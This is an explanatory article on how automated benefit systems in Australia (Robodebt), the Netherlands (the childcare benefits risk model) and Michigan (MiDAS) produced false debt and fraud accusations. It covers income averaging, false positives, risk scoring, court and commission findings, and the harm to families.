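# Automated decisions and the poor: what the Australian, Dutch and Michigan benefit scandals revealed

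## What is an automated decision system, and what does contesting one involve?

Between 2013 and 2019, public agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan used automated systems to accuse people on benefits of owing money or committing fraud, and many of the accusations were false. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The Dutch tax authorities, who began scoring childcare benefit claims with a computer model in 2013, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided fraud cases automatically until August 2015, and the state later reviewed allegations against 49,910 people.

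Those figures count different things, so they shouldn't be added together. The Australian figure comes from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved a settlement between the government and the people it had pursued. It covers everyone against whom the government raised a debt without a legal basis, which is not quite the same as everyone who owed nothing. The Michigan figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) and includes people the agency accused correctly.

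The Dutch figure is the least certain. The estimate of "tens of thousands" comes from Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). About 69,500 parents had applied for redress when applications closed at the end of 2023, according to a government report in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publications portal, but not every applicant was necessarily a victim. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people close to the assessments, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The ministry replied that nobody could draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

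An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, an official decision about a person. Amnesty International uses a narrower definition: a system is automated only if no human takes part, and semi-automated if one does, for instance by reviewing cases the software has picked. Under that definition, the Dutch system was semi-automated, and Michigan's MiDAS was sometimes automated and sometimes semi-automated. The wider definition is more useful because a human's presence can change very little. Michigan's staff followed the same decision rules as the software when they decided a fraud case themselves, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit that five claimants brought over MiDAS.

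### Means-tested benefits

A means-tested benefit goes only to people whose income is low enough, and usually shrinks as their income rises. Dutch childcare benefit, for example, refunds up to 96% of childcare costs for a low-income household and 33.3% for a high-income one. The state pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, so a family that received too much must repay the surplus. Michigan's unemployment insurance instead replaces lost wages, but the agency there also has to know whether a claimant was earning in the weeks of the claim.

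So the agency needs to know both what a person earned and when. Suppose a benefit of $600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. A labourer earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. In the other 13 fortnights the labourer has no work and is correctly paid the full $600 each time, $7,800 in all. If the agency instead spreads the year's earnings of $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, the labourer appears to have earned $1,000 in each, and so to have been entitled to only $100 in each fortnight without work. On that calculation the labourer owes $6,500.

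This is called income averaging. It does no harm to someone who actually earned $1,000 every fortnight, but it gives wrong results for people whose earnings vary. The Federal Court of Australia thought this should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, since many people on benefits have casual, part-time or intermittent work. Michigan had a similar problem. In some cases that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed, the employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency discovered only later that the claimant had not earned them in the weeks of the claim.

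### The five stages of a case

A case passes through selection, calculation or scoring, determination, recovery and appeal, though not always in that order.

Selection often starts with data matching, comparing the records two bodies hold about the same person. Robodebt's software compared income data from the tax office with the fortnightly income people had reported when they claimed. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers paid and what claimants had said about their eligibility. A mismatch may point to fraud, but it may equally come from an honest mistake, an employer's error, or two offices that record income over different periods.

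The next step turns the mismatch into a number. In Australia that number was a sum of money. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the scheme, averaged tax-office income when a difference remained unexplained. In the Netherlands it was a risk score, an estimate of how likely an application was to be inaccurate. The Dutch tax authorities began by scoring each incoming application, then used the scores to select applications.

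A determination is the formal decision that a person owes money or committed fraud, and it takes effect unless somebody overturns it. In Michigan and Australia, the person had a chance to explain beforehand. Michigan gave claimants ten days to respond if they had chosen electronic contact and fourteen if they corresponded on paper. If they didn't answer in time, it made a finding of intentional fraud by default. Robodebt similarly calculated debts from averaged income when the recipient supplied nothing further, so people in both places could end up owing money because they had missed a message.

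Recovery means collecting the money. Australia recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, partly through private debt collectors. Michigan intercepted tax refunds and then garnished wages, which means taking a share of each pay packet before the worker receives it. Michigan Public (2015), a public radio broadcaster, reported that the agency needed no court order to do so. The Dutch sequence was harsher in one respect, because the authorities suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected it, before any official had reached a decision.

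An appeal is any formal way to ask for a decision to be changed, from an internal review to a tribunal or a court. The time limit for appealing starts at the determination. Michigan allowed 30 days and began collecting only after that period ended, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that, because of notification errors, many claimants learned of the charge after the deadline had passed.

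In principle, a human could step in at almost any stage. Michigan's staff could do every step of adjudicating a case except generating the questionnaire, and the word "batch" beside a step in the file meant that the software had done it alone. In the Dutch system, an official was involved at the determination stage. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label an application fraudulent but received no information about why its score was high. Robodebt automated both the matching and the averaging. Appeal is the only stage whose purpose is human review, and it happens only if the accused person starts it.

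### Fixed rules and trained models

A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote in advance. MiDAS ran on "logic trees", which are chains of if-then steps. It recorded fraud if a claimant did not reply in time or picked certain answers on the form. The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Robodebt's rule, a division followed by a comparison, was if anything simpler. Both systems were mainly rule-based, and neither fits the popular picture of an inscrutable algorithm.

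A trained model is built from examples. Developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, and a program works out which features tend to go with which outcome. Amnesty International describes a model of this kind in the Dutch system, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator. The tax authorities developed it by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. It contained several dozen risk factors, each worth points according to its weight, and the risk score was the total. The more a new application resembled old ones that officials had classed as inaccurate, the higher it scored. Part of the model was self-learning, meaning that it could adjust how it worked as new cases came in, without a programmer writing the change.

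Faults are easier to find in a written rule than in a trained model. A bad rule is wrong in the same way for everyone in the same position, and anyone who can read it can see the mistake. Robodebt's mistake was to assume steady earnings. A trained model inherits whatever was wrong with its examples. If officials used to check one group of families more closely, they will have found more errors there, and the model will score that group higher. The score is also harder to contest. A claimant can rebut a false income figure with a payslip, but no document can rebut a score based on resemblance to other people's applications.

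Still, the model was only one part of the Dutch affair. Amnesty International concentrates on it in its report, but also blames harsh policies, rigid readings of the law and ruthless debt collection for the harm.

### Why a good test can accuse mostly innocent people

A false positive is someone the system flags for debt, error or fraud, but who owes nothing or did nothing wrong. Even a fairly good test produces many false positives when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 2% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a test catches 90% of the fraudsters but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants.

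| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 people flagged, 4,900 (73%) are innocent. The test is right about 94,900 people out of 100,000, so its seller could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. Most of the people flagged are innocent because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so even the small share of them wrongly flagged is more people than the large share of fraudsters caught. The rarer fraud is, the larger the share of flagged people who are innocent. If only 0.5% of claimants cheat, 92% of the people flagged by the same test are innocent.

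The test is still useful for deciding whose file to open first. An investigator who picks claimants at random will find 2 fraudsters in every 100, while one who works from the flagged list will find about 27. But the test is a terrible way to decide who is guilty, because about 73 of every 100 flagged claimants have committed no fraud. The harm begins when an agency skips the investigation and treats the flag as its decision.

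The numbers in that example are made up, but there are real ones from Michigan. The state re-examined 40,195 cases that the computer alone had resolved and that nobody had appealed, and it reversed 85% of the fraud findings. In most of the reversals across the whole review, however, the person had received benefits without being entitled to them but had not intended any fraud. These people still owed something, but not the penalty for fraud, which could be four times the overpayment.

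### What contesting a decision takes

An innocent person who is flagged has to get the decision reversed. They need notice of the decision, the reasons for it, time, evidence, money and a body with the power to overturn it, and they can lose for lack of any one of these.

Contesting a decision starts with notice, because people can't challenge a decision they don't know about. MiDAS posted questionnaires to claimants' online accounts, but it searched up to six years back, so many recipients had stopped claiming long before. In another opinion in the Cahoo case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described questionnaires that went to dormant accounts or were never sent, with no other notice to the claimant. David Vela, an electrician whom Michigan Public interviewed, did not know of any fraud charge until he began losing a quarter of his weekly pay.

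A person who does hear of the accusation then needs to know the reasons for it, or they can only guess at what to disprove. Michigan's notices gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid, but no grounds for believing that the claimant had lied on purpose, which was the accusation that carried the penalty. Dutch parents who asked what was wrong with their application, or which document was missing, often got no answer.

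People contesting a decision need free hours to make calls and find papers, as well as enough days before the deadline. Debt recovery reduces those free hours. Vela was working twelve hours a day, six days a week, to cover his bills while the state took part of his wages.

An agency that claims a debt normally has the burden of proof, meaning it must show that the debt exists. These systems in effect reversed that burden, and the accused had to prove that there was no debt. Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, so someone who heard from the agency in late 2016 might have needed payslips from a casual job six years earlier. Those who could produce such records did get a different calculation. The Federal Court of Australia identified about 202,000 people in the class action whose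 debts were based on payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided, and not on averaging.

Cost can also stop people from contesting a decision. Robodebt's unlawful debts averaged a little over A$4,000 a person, while the reasonable legal costs of the class action came to A$8.4 million, which nobody would spend to escape a single debt. The law firm took the case on a no-win, no-fee basis and promised to cover the claimants if the court ordered them to pay the government's costs. The judge thought the case probably could not have been brought otherwise. An internal review costs far less than a lawsuit, but a person whose refunds or wages the agency is already taking has less to spend on any kind of help. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an independent public inquiry, recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless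 a law expressly allows it to continue.

Finally, somebody must be able to reverse the decision and willing to consider whether it was right, not just whether the appeal arrived on time. Even then, when a tribunal cancels one person's debt, the rule behind it still affects everyone else unless the agency changes the rule or other people learn that the tribunal rejected it. The Royal Commission wanted Australia's new review tribunal to publish its first-instance social security decisions whenever they involve significant conclusions of law, so that other people could at least find them.

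## How did Australia's Robodebt scheme create debts that people did not owe?

In May 2015 the Australian government announced a plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The Department of Human Services, later renamed Services Australia, had compared its records with the tax office's for the three financial years from 2010–11 and found 866,857 possible overpayments. Its staff had been investigating about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt, the department set out to collect on the rest without investigating them. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the scheme worked.

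### From tax record to debt notice

The tax office supplied the total that each employer had reported paying a person in a financial year (July to June). If that total didn't match the earnings the person had declared while claiming, the department sent them a letter telling them to explain the difference online. The staff who set up the system left the compliance division's phone number out of the letter because the savings depended on people using a website instead of talking to officials.

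Online, the person saw the employer's name, the total pay and a period of employment. The employer supplied the period and did not have to be more precise than the financial year, so a job of a few weeks could appear as a full year's work. If the person did not answer, or could not supply details that explained the difference, the software averaged the pay over the fortnights in that period. It did the same if the person agreed with the figures. Some people agreed because the total was correct and the department had not warned them that confirming it would trigger the averaging, which could give them a false debt.

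The software recorded an overpayment wherever the averaged pay exceeded what a person could earn before the benefit began to shrink. The department then issued a debt notice that did not explain the calculation, and added a 10% penalty that it called a recovery fee. It deducted the money from current benefits, or told people who no longer received benefits to set up a repayment plan. If they didn't respond, it brought in debt collectors, and it could also take their tax refunds.

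The department had good evidence that most people would not respond, because about 60% of the 2,600 people in a pilot in May and June 2015 had not, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Letters to former recipients often went to addresses they had left or online accounts they no longer checked. The department still began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system.

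Those who did respond had trouble finding old payslips, which the department's website had advised people to keep for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. The software also sometimes deleted earnings that a person had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name across the two sets of records.

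### The checks that staff used to make

*Debt by design* (Whiteford 2021) dates the data matching to 1991, but before 2015 a mismatch only started an investigation. Compliance officers took the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation and, if there wasn't, required the employer to give details of what it had paid. The department could raise a debt only after these checks. The Attorney-General's Department notes that officers seldom used income averages, and that when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result would be reliable.

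Under Robodebt, the department stopped having an officer read the file and stopped contacting the employer. It could still legally demand records from employers, but it left recipients to find the evidence themselves. It also stopped limiting its interventions to the most suspicious cases. Whiteford cites a Senate committee's finding that interventions rose from 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 in 2016–17.

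Even with accurate calculations, the plan would probably have recovered less money than the government expected. Officers had already reviewed the most promising files for the years the plan covered, and the Royal Commission thought they had probably recovered most of the money that could be found.

After an outcry in early 2017, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before any calculation that used averaging. But the department still used averages in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations from 2017–18 to 2019–20, depending on the year and the version of the program. The manual check added no evidence unless the official obtained a payslip.

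### A worked example

In an example with simplified rates, a student earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and claims no benefit. For the other 13 fortnights, the student earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. The student reports everything correctly and owes nothing.

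The year's earnings are 13 × $1,600 = $20,800. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $800 each. The department compares the benefit it paid with the benefit due to someone who earned $800:

| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $800 |
| Earnings above $150 | $0 | $650 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $325 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $175 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $325 |

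Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is 13 × $325 = $4,225, and the 10% penalty brings it to $4,647.50. The student was entitled to all $6,500 of the benefits they received, but the department demands 65% of that back, not counting the penalty.

The $4,225 debt depends on how the employer filled in a form. If the employer had reported the 13 fortnights in which the student actually worked, the software would have put $1,600 in each of those and nothing in the rest, and would have found no debt on the same wages.

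Even if the department knew the exact dates of a job, averaging would still create a false debt for a casual worker whose pay varies. Suppose someone earns $1,600 one fortnight and nothing the next, and stays registered for the benefit all year. At the same rates, they should receive nothing in the paid fortnight and $500 in the unpaid one. Their average income is again $800, which implies a benefit of $175 in each fortnight, or $350 for the pair. Even if the department credits the worker with the $175 for the paid fortnight, it finds an overpayment of $150 for every pair of fortnights, or $1,950 over the year.

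### How rare steady earnings were

Very few recipients with earnings had the steady pay that averaging assumes. Whiteford, of the Australian National University, analysed government data in the *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) and described the results in an article on the tax policy website Austaxpolicy. The data covered 2010–11 to 2018–19 and five benefits, whose recipients made up about 91% of the people under review.

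Few recipients with earnings had a stable income over a financial year: fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on Newstart (the main unemployment benefit) or the student payment Austudy, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Among the others, more than 90% had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over A$200. At the rates in the worked example, overstating someone's earnings by A$200 can cut a fortnight's benefit by A$100.

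Whiteford's figures measure how often the assumption of steady earnings was false. The share of debts that were wrong could be different, because uneven earnings don't always produce a debt. The department ran a more direct test in 2014, before the scheme began. It compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That figure includes small differences as well as large ones.

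Students and casual workers were especially exposed. The Australian academic year runs roughly from March to November, so a student who moves from a job into study usually does so in the middle of a tax year. About 53% of casual workers in 2014 had pay that changed from one pay period to the next. Many people also moved on and off benefits. About 783,000 were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point that year. Austaxpolicy reports that successive governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. The department was now raising debts against people because they had done this kind of work.

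The public debate was about a much smaller error rate. The department announced that about 80% of the letters it sent from July to December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% its error rate. The department denied this with some justification, because a request for an explanation is not yet a debt. But both sides overlooked the worst errors, which were among the 80%, where the department had raised debts that might not exist.

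Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many of those debts were wrong. The University of Wollongong estimates that the department raised about 567,000 debts by averaging. It reports that in 2020 the government conceded that about 470,000 debts, or 83%, were false. But the government's refund policy covered every debt raised wholly or partly by averaging, so some of the people it repaid may have owed a smaller sum.

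### Why the debts were unlawful

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The aim is to support people while they have little or no income, even if they earned well six months earlier. Parliament could have written a different test, but to make these debts lawful it would have had to change the terms of payments people had received years earlier.

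The Act allowed some forms of averaging in limited circumstances, and an official could reasonably rely on an average if other evidence, such as the recipient's confirmation of regular pay, showed that it matched the person's real income. Under Robodebt, the department relied on averages without such evidence.

Officials defended averaging as a last resort, used only after a person had been given the chance to supply better figures. An agency does need some way to deal with people who ignore its letters, but a failure to reply isn't evidence of income, and the department could still have asked the employer. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) argues that if the calculation is inaccurate to start with, a person's failure to respond gives the agency no basis for claiming a debt. The penalty had even less support, because to impose it the department had to be satisfied that the person had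 knowingly given misleading information or had broken a legal duty to report, and an average can't establish either. Government lawyers had questioned the method in 2014, and tribunal members later set aside debts because of it, but the department kept using it.

The scheme finally ended because of a court case that Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, brought for Deanna Amato, a local government worker who had once claimed a student payment. She had worked full-time for the first half of the 2011–12 financial year, then stopped work to study. The department averaged her income over the whole year, decided that she had misreported her earnings from April to June 2012, and sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived. She did not have to update her address because she had stopped claiming. The department raised a debt of A$2,754 and penalised her for not answering. She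 found out about the debt when it took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she went to court, the department used its powers to get records from her former employer and bank, and concluded that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

On 19 November 2019, about a week after Amato's lawyers filed their arguments, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax-office income. On 25 November it conceded her case in a letter to the Federal Court. Two days later Justice Davies made orders, agreed by both sides, declaring the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported that the orders described how the department had spread Amato's income across 26 fortnights. They also stated that the department had no probative material, meaning nothing capable of proving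 a debt of that amount. Whiteford explains that it was therefore irrational, in the legal sense, to conclude that she owed the money.

Because the government had conceded, the judge never had to decide the point in a contested hearing, and the orders covered only one woman's debt. The government closed the rest of the scheme on 30 June 2020. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia made a general declaration, with some qualifications, that decisions relying solely on averaged tax-office income were invalid.

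### How many people, and how much money

Published counts of Robodebt's victims range from under 400,000 to more than 500,000, mainly because they cover different groups. About 381,000 people had paid something towards an averaged debt and were due refunds, which the Royal Commission put at A$746 million. The Federal Court of Australia's figure of about 433,000 also includes people who had been pursued but had not paid. Whiteford puts the number eligible for compensation under the class action's first settlement at about 400,000. The court has since set that settlement aside (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

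The best figure for the number of people whom the government unlawfully accused of owing money is 433,000. The Prime Minister of Australia's July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to "more than 500,000 victims", but that figure may partly reflect the number of debts. The government faced recalculating more than 500,000 debts after the Amato case, and one person could have several. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021), in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*, count some 648,000 members of the class action, but those include people whose debts were based on payslips or bank statements.

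Whiteford reports that nearly 60% of the reviews that ended in a debt between 2016 and 2019 concerned people under 35, who made up just under 39% of benefit recipients. Just over half of these reviews involved people who no longer received any payment.

The government lost money on the scheme. As its plans grew, it budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The Attorney-General's Department puts the actual savings at about A$406 million and the cost of running and unwinding the scheme at about A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million.

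### The Royal Commission's findings and the human cost

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department had used it, neither gave accurate results nor complied with the Act. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that officials rushed the scheme into operation with remarkably little interest in whether it was lawful or how it would affect recipients, and that some were later dishonest to conceal its lack of a legal basis. She thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the start of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. The evidence before her was that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule, although ministers had talked a good deal about welfare cheats.

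Even people who proved they owed nothing found the process slow and stressful. The commission had no doubt that others paid money they did not owe because they were practically or psychologically unable to disprove the debt. Witnesses described feeling vilified and worn down, and some said a debt demand had led them to consider suicide.

Some of the people the department pursued died by suicide. Two mothers gave evidence to the commission about sons who had died, and the commission knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter the department sent in 2017. It was confident there had been more. It gave no total because Services Australia could not provide one and the commission accepted that reliable figures would be hard to gather.

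The department could put a marker on the file of anyone who might need help, which could entitle them to a review with a staff member's assistance. But it had decided that some markers, including those for released prisoners and people with heavy caring duties, were irrelevant to these reviews, and for at least part of the scheme it offered the assistance only to people whose marker was current. According to the Attorney-General's Department, one of the men who died should have had a marker. The department running the reviews had known since September 2015 that he had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts.

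## How did the Dutch childcare benefits system come to treat families as fraudsters?

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities introduced a computer model that picked out claims for an official to check. The official could then stop the benefit and reclaim everything a family had received, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid bill. Unlike Robodebt's software, the model did not calculate debts.

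### Paying first and checking later

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Parents must work or study, use a registered provider, and pay the part of the bill that the state does not cover. The poorest families may pay as little as 4% of the cost, but they still have to prove that they paid it.

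The benefits office, part of the tax authorities, bases payments on the income and childcare hours a parent expects, and usually pays before checking the claim. Parents who cannot afford to pay a nursery up front depend on this arrangement, but it also makes fraud easier. The lowest earners receive the largest share of their costs, so they have the most to repay if something goes wrong.

From 2011, political decisions pushed the office towards fighting fraud. The pressure grew with the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Amnesty International reports that the tax authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them, which gave officials a reason to reclaim as much as they could.

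### The risk classification model

The fullest description of the model is in a letter to parliament of 26 November 2021 from the junior finance minister responsible for benefits (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office ran the model every month, just before making payments, to score new claims for childcare and rent benefit and changes to existing ones.

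The model learned from thousands of past claims which features separated correct claims from incorrect ones, and it set its own thresholds. For example, if mistakes were more common among families living more than 10 kilometres from their childcare, a longer distance counted as a sign of risk. The better a feature separated the two groups, the more weight it carried, so the weights changed as staff added new examples.

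In the childcare version, these features included income, existing benefit debts, the type of childcare, the number and ages of the children, and whether the parent had a partner. Each claim received a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as staffing allowed. Between 2014 and 2019 they checked about 26,000 childcare claims this way, or roughly 370 a month.

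One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The office included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff believed that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. A "no" raised the score, but never by enough on its own to get a claim selected. In the May 2018 version, one answer was worth 8 points and the other minus 1, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Another indicator was the time since a person had received a Dutch citizen service number. The model's documentation describes this indicator as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country.

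The people whom officials checked were very different from the average recipient. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis from April 2022, compares the two groups for 2015 to 2019:

| Childcare benefit | Claimants checked after selection | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Average income of applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
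| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

Nobody can say exactly how much weight the model gave to low income, because the effect of each indicator depended on the others. The government partly explains the pattern by saying that low earners receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest debts, but the model ranked claims by the likelihood of a mistake, not by the money at stake. A small parental contribution also counted heavily, because officials had found more mistakes in such claims. The rules require only a small contribution from the poorest families, so this indicator was probably in part a second measure of low income.

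The office removed the citizenship indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict mistakes, but the imbalance continued. In one month of 2019, people without Dutch nationality accounted for 21% of the 1,000 highest scores, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Other indicators must therefore have raised the scores of many of the same people.

### What the official knew

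The official who received a file did not know its score or why it had been selected. A very high score therefore could not influence the official, but the official also could not recognise and disregard a bad reason for suspicion. The official checked the claim against the legal requirements and could ask the parent for a few documents or for full evidence covering a longer period.

Amnesty International states that selection immediately suspended a family's benefit. But according to the State Secretary for Finance, new claimants had to wait for their first payment, sometimes for months, while existing recipients kept their old amount without any increase they had asked for. The tax authorities' evidence to the data protection regulator fits this account. So a family already receiving the benefit normally kept it until an official intervened.

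The official was supposed to write to the parent, send a reminder if the answer was missing or incomplete, and stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. In some procedures, however, the office stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder. Often it sent no reminder. The office's figures for 2014 to 2019, in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, show that officials stopped the benefit in 10,181 childcare cases, 39% of those they checked. In 6,699 of these they had asked for documents but never sent a reminder. They reduced the benefit in another 24% of cases, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%.

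Although 63% of the checks ended in a cut, this figure is not a reliable measure of the model's accuracy, because parents could have their benefit cut even if they were entitled to it. Parents sent no documents in reply to about 43% of the letters asking for them, and an official could stop the benefit for that reason alone. The office then used the officials' conclusions as new training examples, so the model was to some extent learning which parents would fail to send in their paperwork. The office also trained it on some randomly chosen claims, which would have limited this effect without removing it.

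### Group investigations, the blacklist and the label

Many families also came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. From 2013, a team known as CAF investigated people whom the tax authorities suspected of organising fraud, often the owners of childcare agencies. The authorities could then decide to check the parents who used the agency. Nextens, a Dutch tax news site, reports a complaint from a nursery in Almere where half the parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin.

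Staff also searched for fraud by nationality. In July 2013 the office ordered monthly counts of claimants by nationality to look for sudden increases. Amnesty International reports that a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) reported that the office had passed risk scores to the team that helped decide when to open a group investigation. Four months earlier, in a letter of 8 December 2021, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) had wrongly told parliament that the group investigations had not used the model.

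The tax authorities also kept a fraud blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). An employee manually selected which reports of possible fraud to enter in it. About half of the people on the benefits office's part of the blacklist also went on a watch list, and officials checked every new claim or change those people made, often for years. The government could not explain why some people were on the watch list and others were not. FSV had no automatic link to the model, but staff originally trained the model on cases from FSV's predecessor. The tax authorities shut FSV down in February 2020.

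The label "intent or gross negligence" harmed families when the office collected their debts. Parents who could not afford the standard payment plan could ask for one based on their means, but the office refused if it decided that the debt had arisen from intent or gross negligence. Officials often applied the label with too little evidence. According to Amnesty International, people whom officials had marked as fraudsters got it automatically if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. Without a personal plan, some families had to live on less than the subsistence minimum. The tax authorities also sometimes refused to join a voluntary settlement of a family's debts.

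### All-or-nothing recovery

Until October 2019, officials applied the law so strictly that a parent who had not paid or could not document the whole contribution could lose the entire benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, had upheld this reading.

Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000. The state paid €9,000 and the parent owed the provider the other €1,000, but the parent could document only €800 of it. At the same 90% rate, the €9,800 of documented costs entitled the parent to €8,820, so the parent should have repaid €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the office reclaimed the full €9,000, 50 times as much. The parent no longer had the money because it had gone to the childcare provider.

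The same mistake cost a richer family less. On childcare costs of €10,000, a family whose income entitled it to 33.3% would have received €3,330, so it could not have had to repay more than that. A family on the 96% rate would have had to repay €9,600.

The rule also made the "intent or gross negligence" label more likely, because reclaiming everything could turn a debt of €180, far below the €3,000 threshold, into one of €9,000. A parent could therefore lose the chance of an affordable payment plan only because the rule had made the debt so large.

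### Families, debts and children

The tens of thousands of falsely accused parents could easily face demands for five-figure sums, particularly if the authorities reclaimed several years of benefits at once. In the childcare cases that the model selected, officials cut the annual benefit by an average of €4,488, from an average of €9,971. The cut was more than €10,000 in 4,742 cases, and the largest was €75,224. These figures each cover a single year's benefit, so they do not show a family's total debt.

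Some families could no longer pay their rent or mortgage and lost their homes. Parents lost jobs, became ill or divorced. The authorities also placed about 1,675 children of recognised victims in care between 2015 and 2021, but it is much less clear that the scandal caused this. Government statisticians found that these families had been more likely than other benefit recipients to come into contact with child protection even before the office pursued them. Afterwards, they were no more likely to do so than families in similar circumstances. This is evidence against the scandal having caused most of the placements. But debt may still have pushed some families into crisis without a visible effect on the average, and the comparison is valid only if the researchers correctly identified when each family's trouble began.

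In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The cabinet admitted that the tax authorities had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign nationality, including those who were also Dutch.

### How much of the harm came from the model?

The main investigations reached different conclusions, partly because they covered different questions. Amnesty International examined whether the model discriminated and concluded that it amounted to racial profiling. The government objected that checking for Dutch citizenship is not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. This defence is weak because a model that raises the scores of people without Dutch citizenship treats them differently because of their nationality. But Amnesty International does not claim that the model caused all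 the harm.

The data protection regulator found that the tax authorities had broken the law by keeping data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities, by using nationality in the model, and by using it to search for organised fraud. It also judged the last two practices discriminatory. In July 2017 the tax authorities had told the regulator that they did not use nationality to select claimants for extra checks, but in April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that their answers had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021 and imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over FSV in April 2022. Its findings do not show how many families would have avoided a debt without the discrimination.

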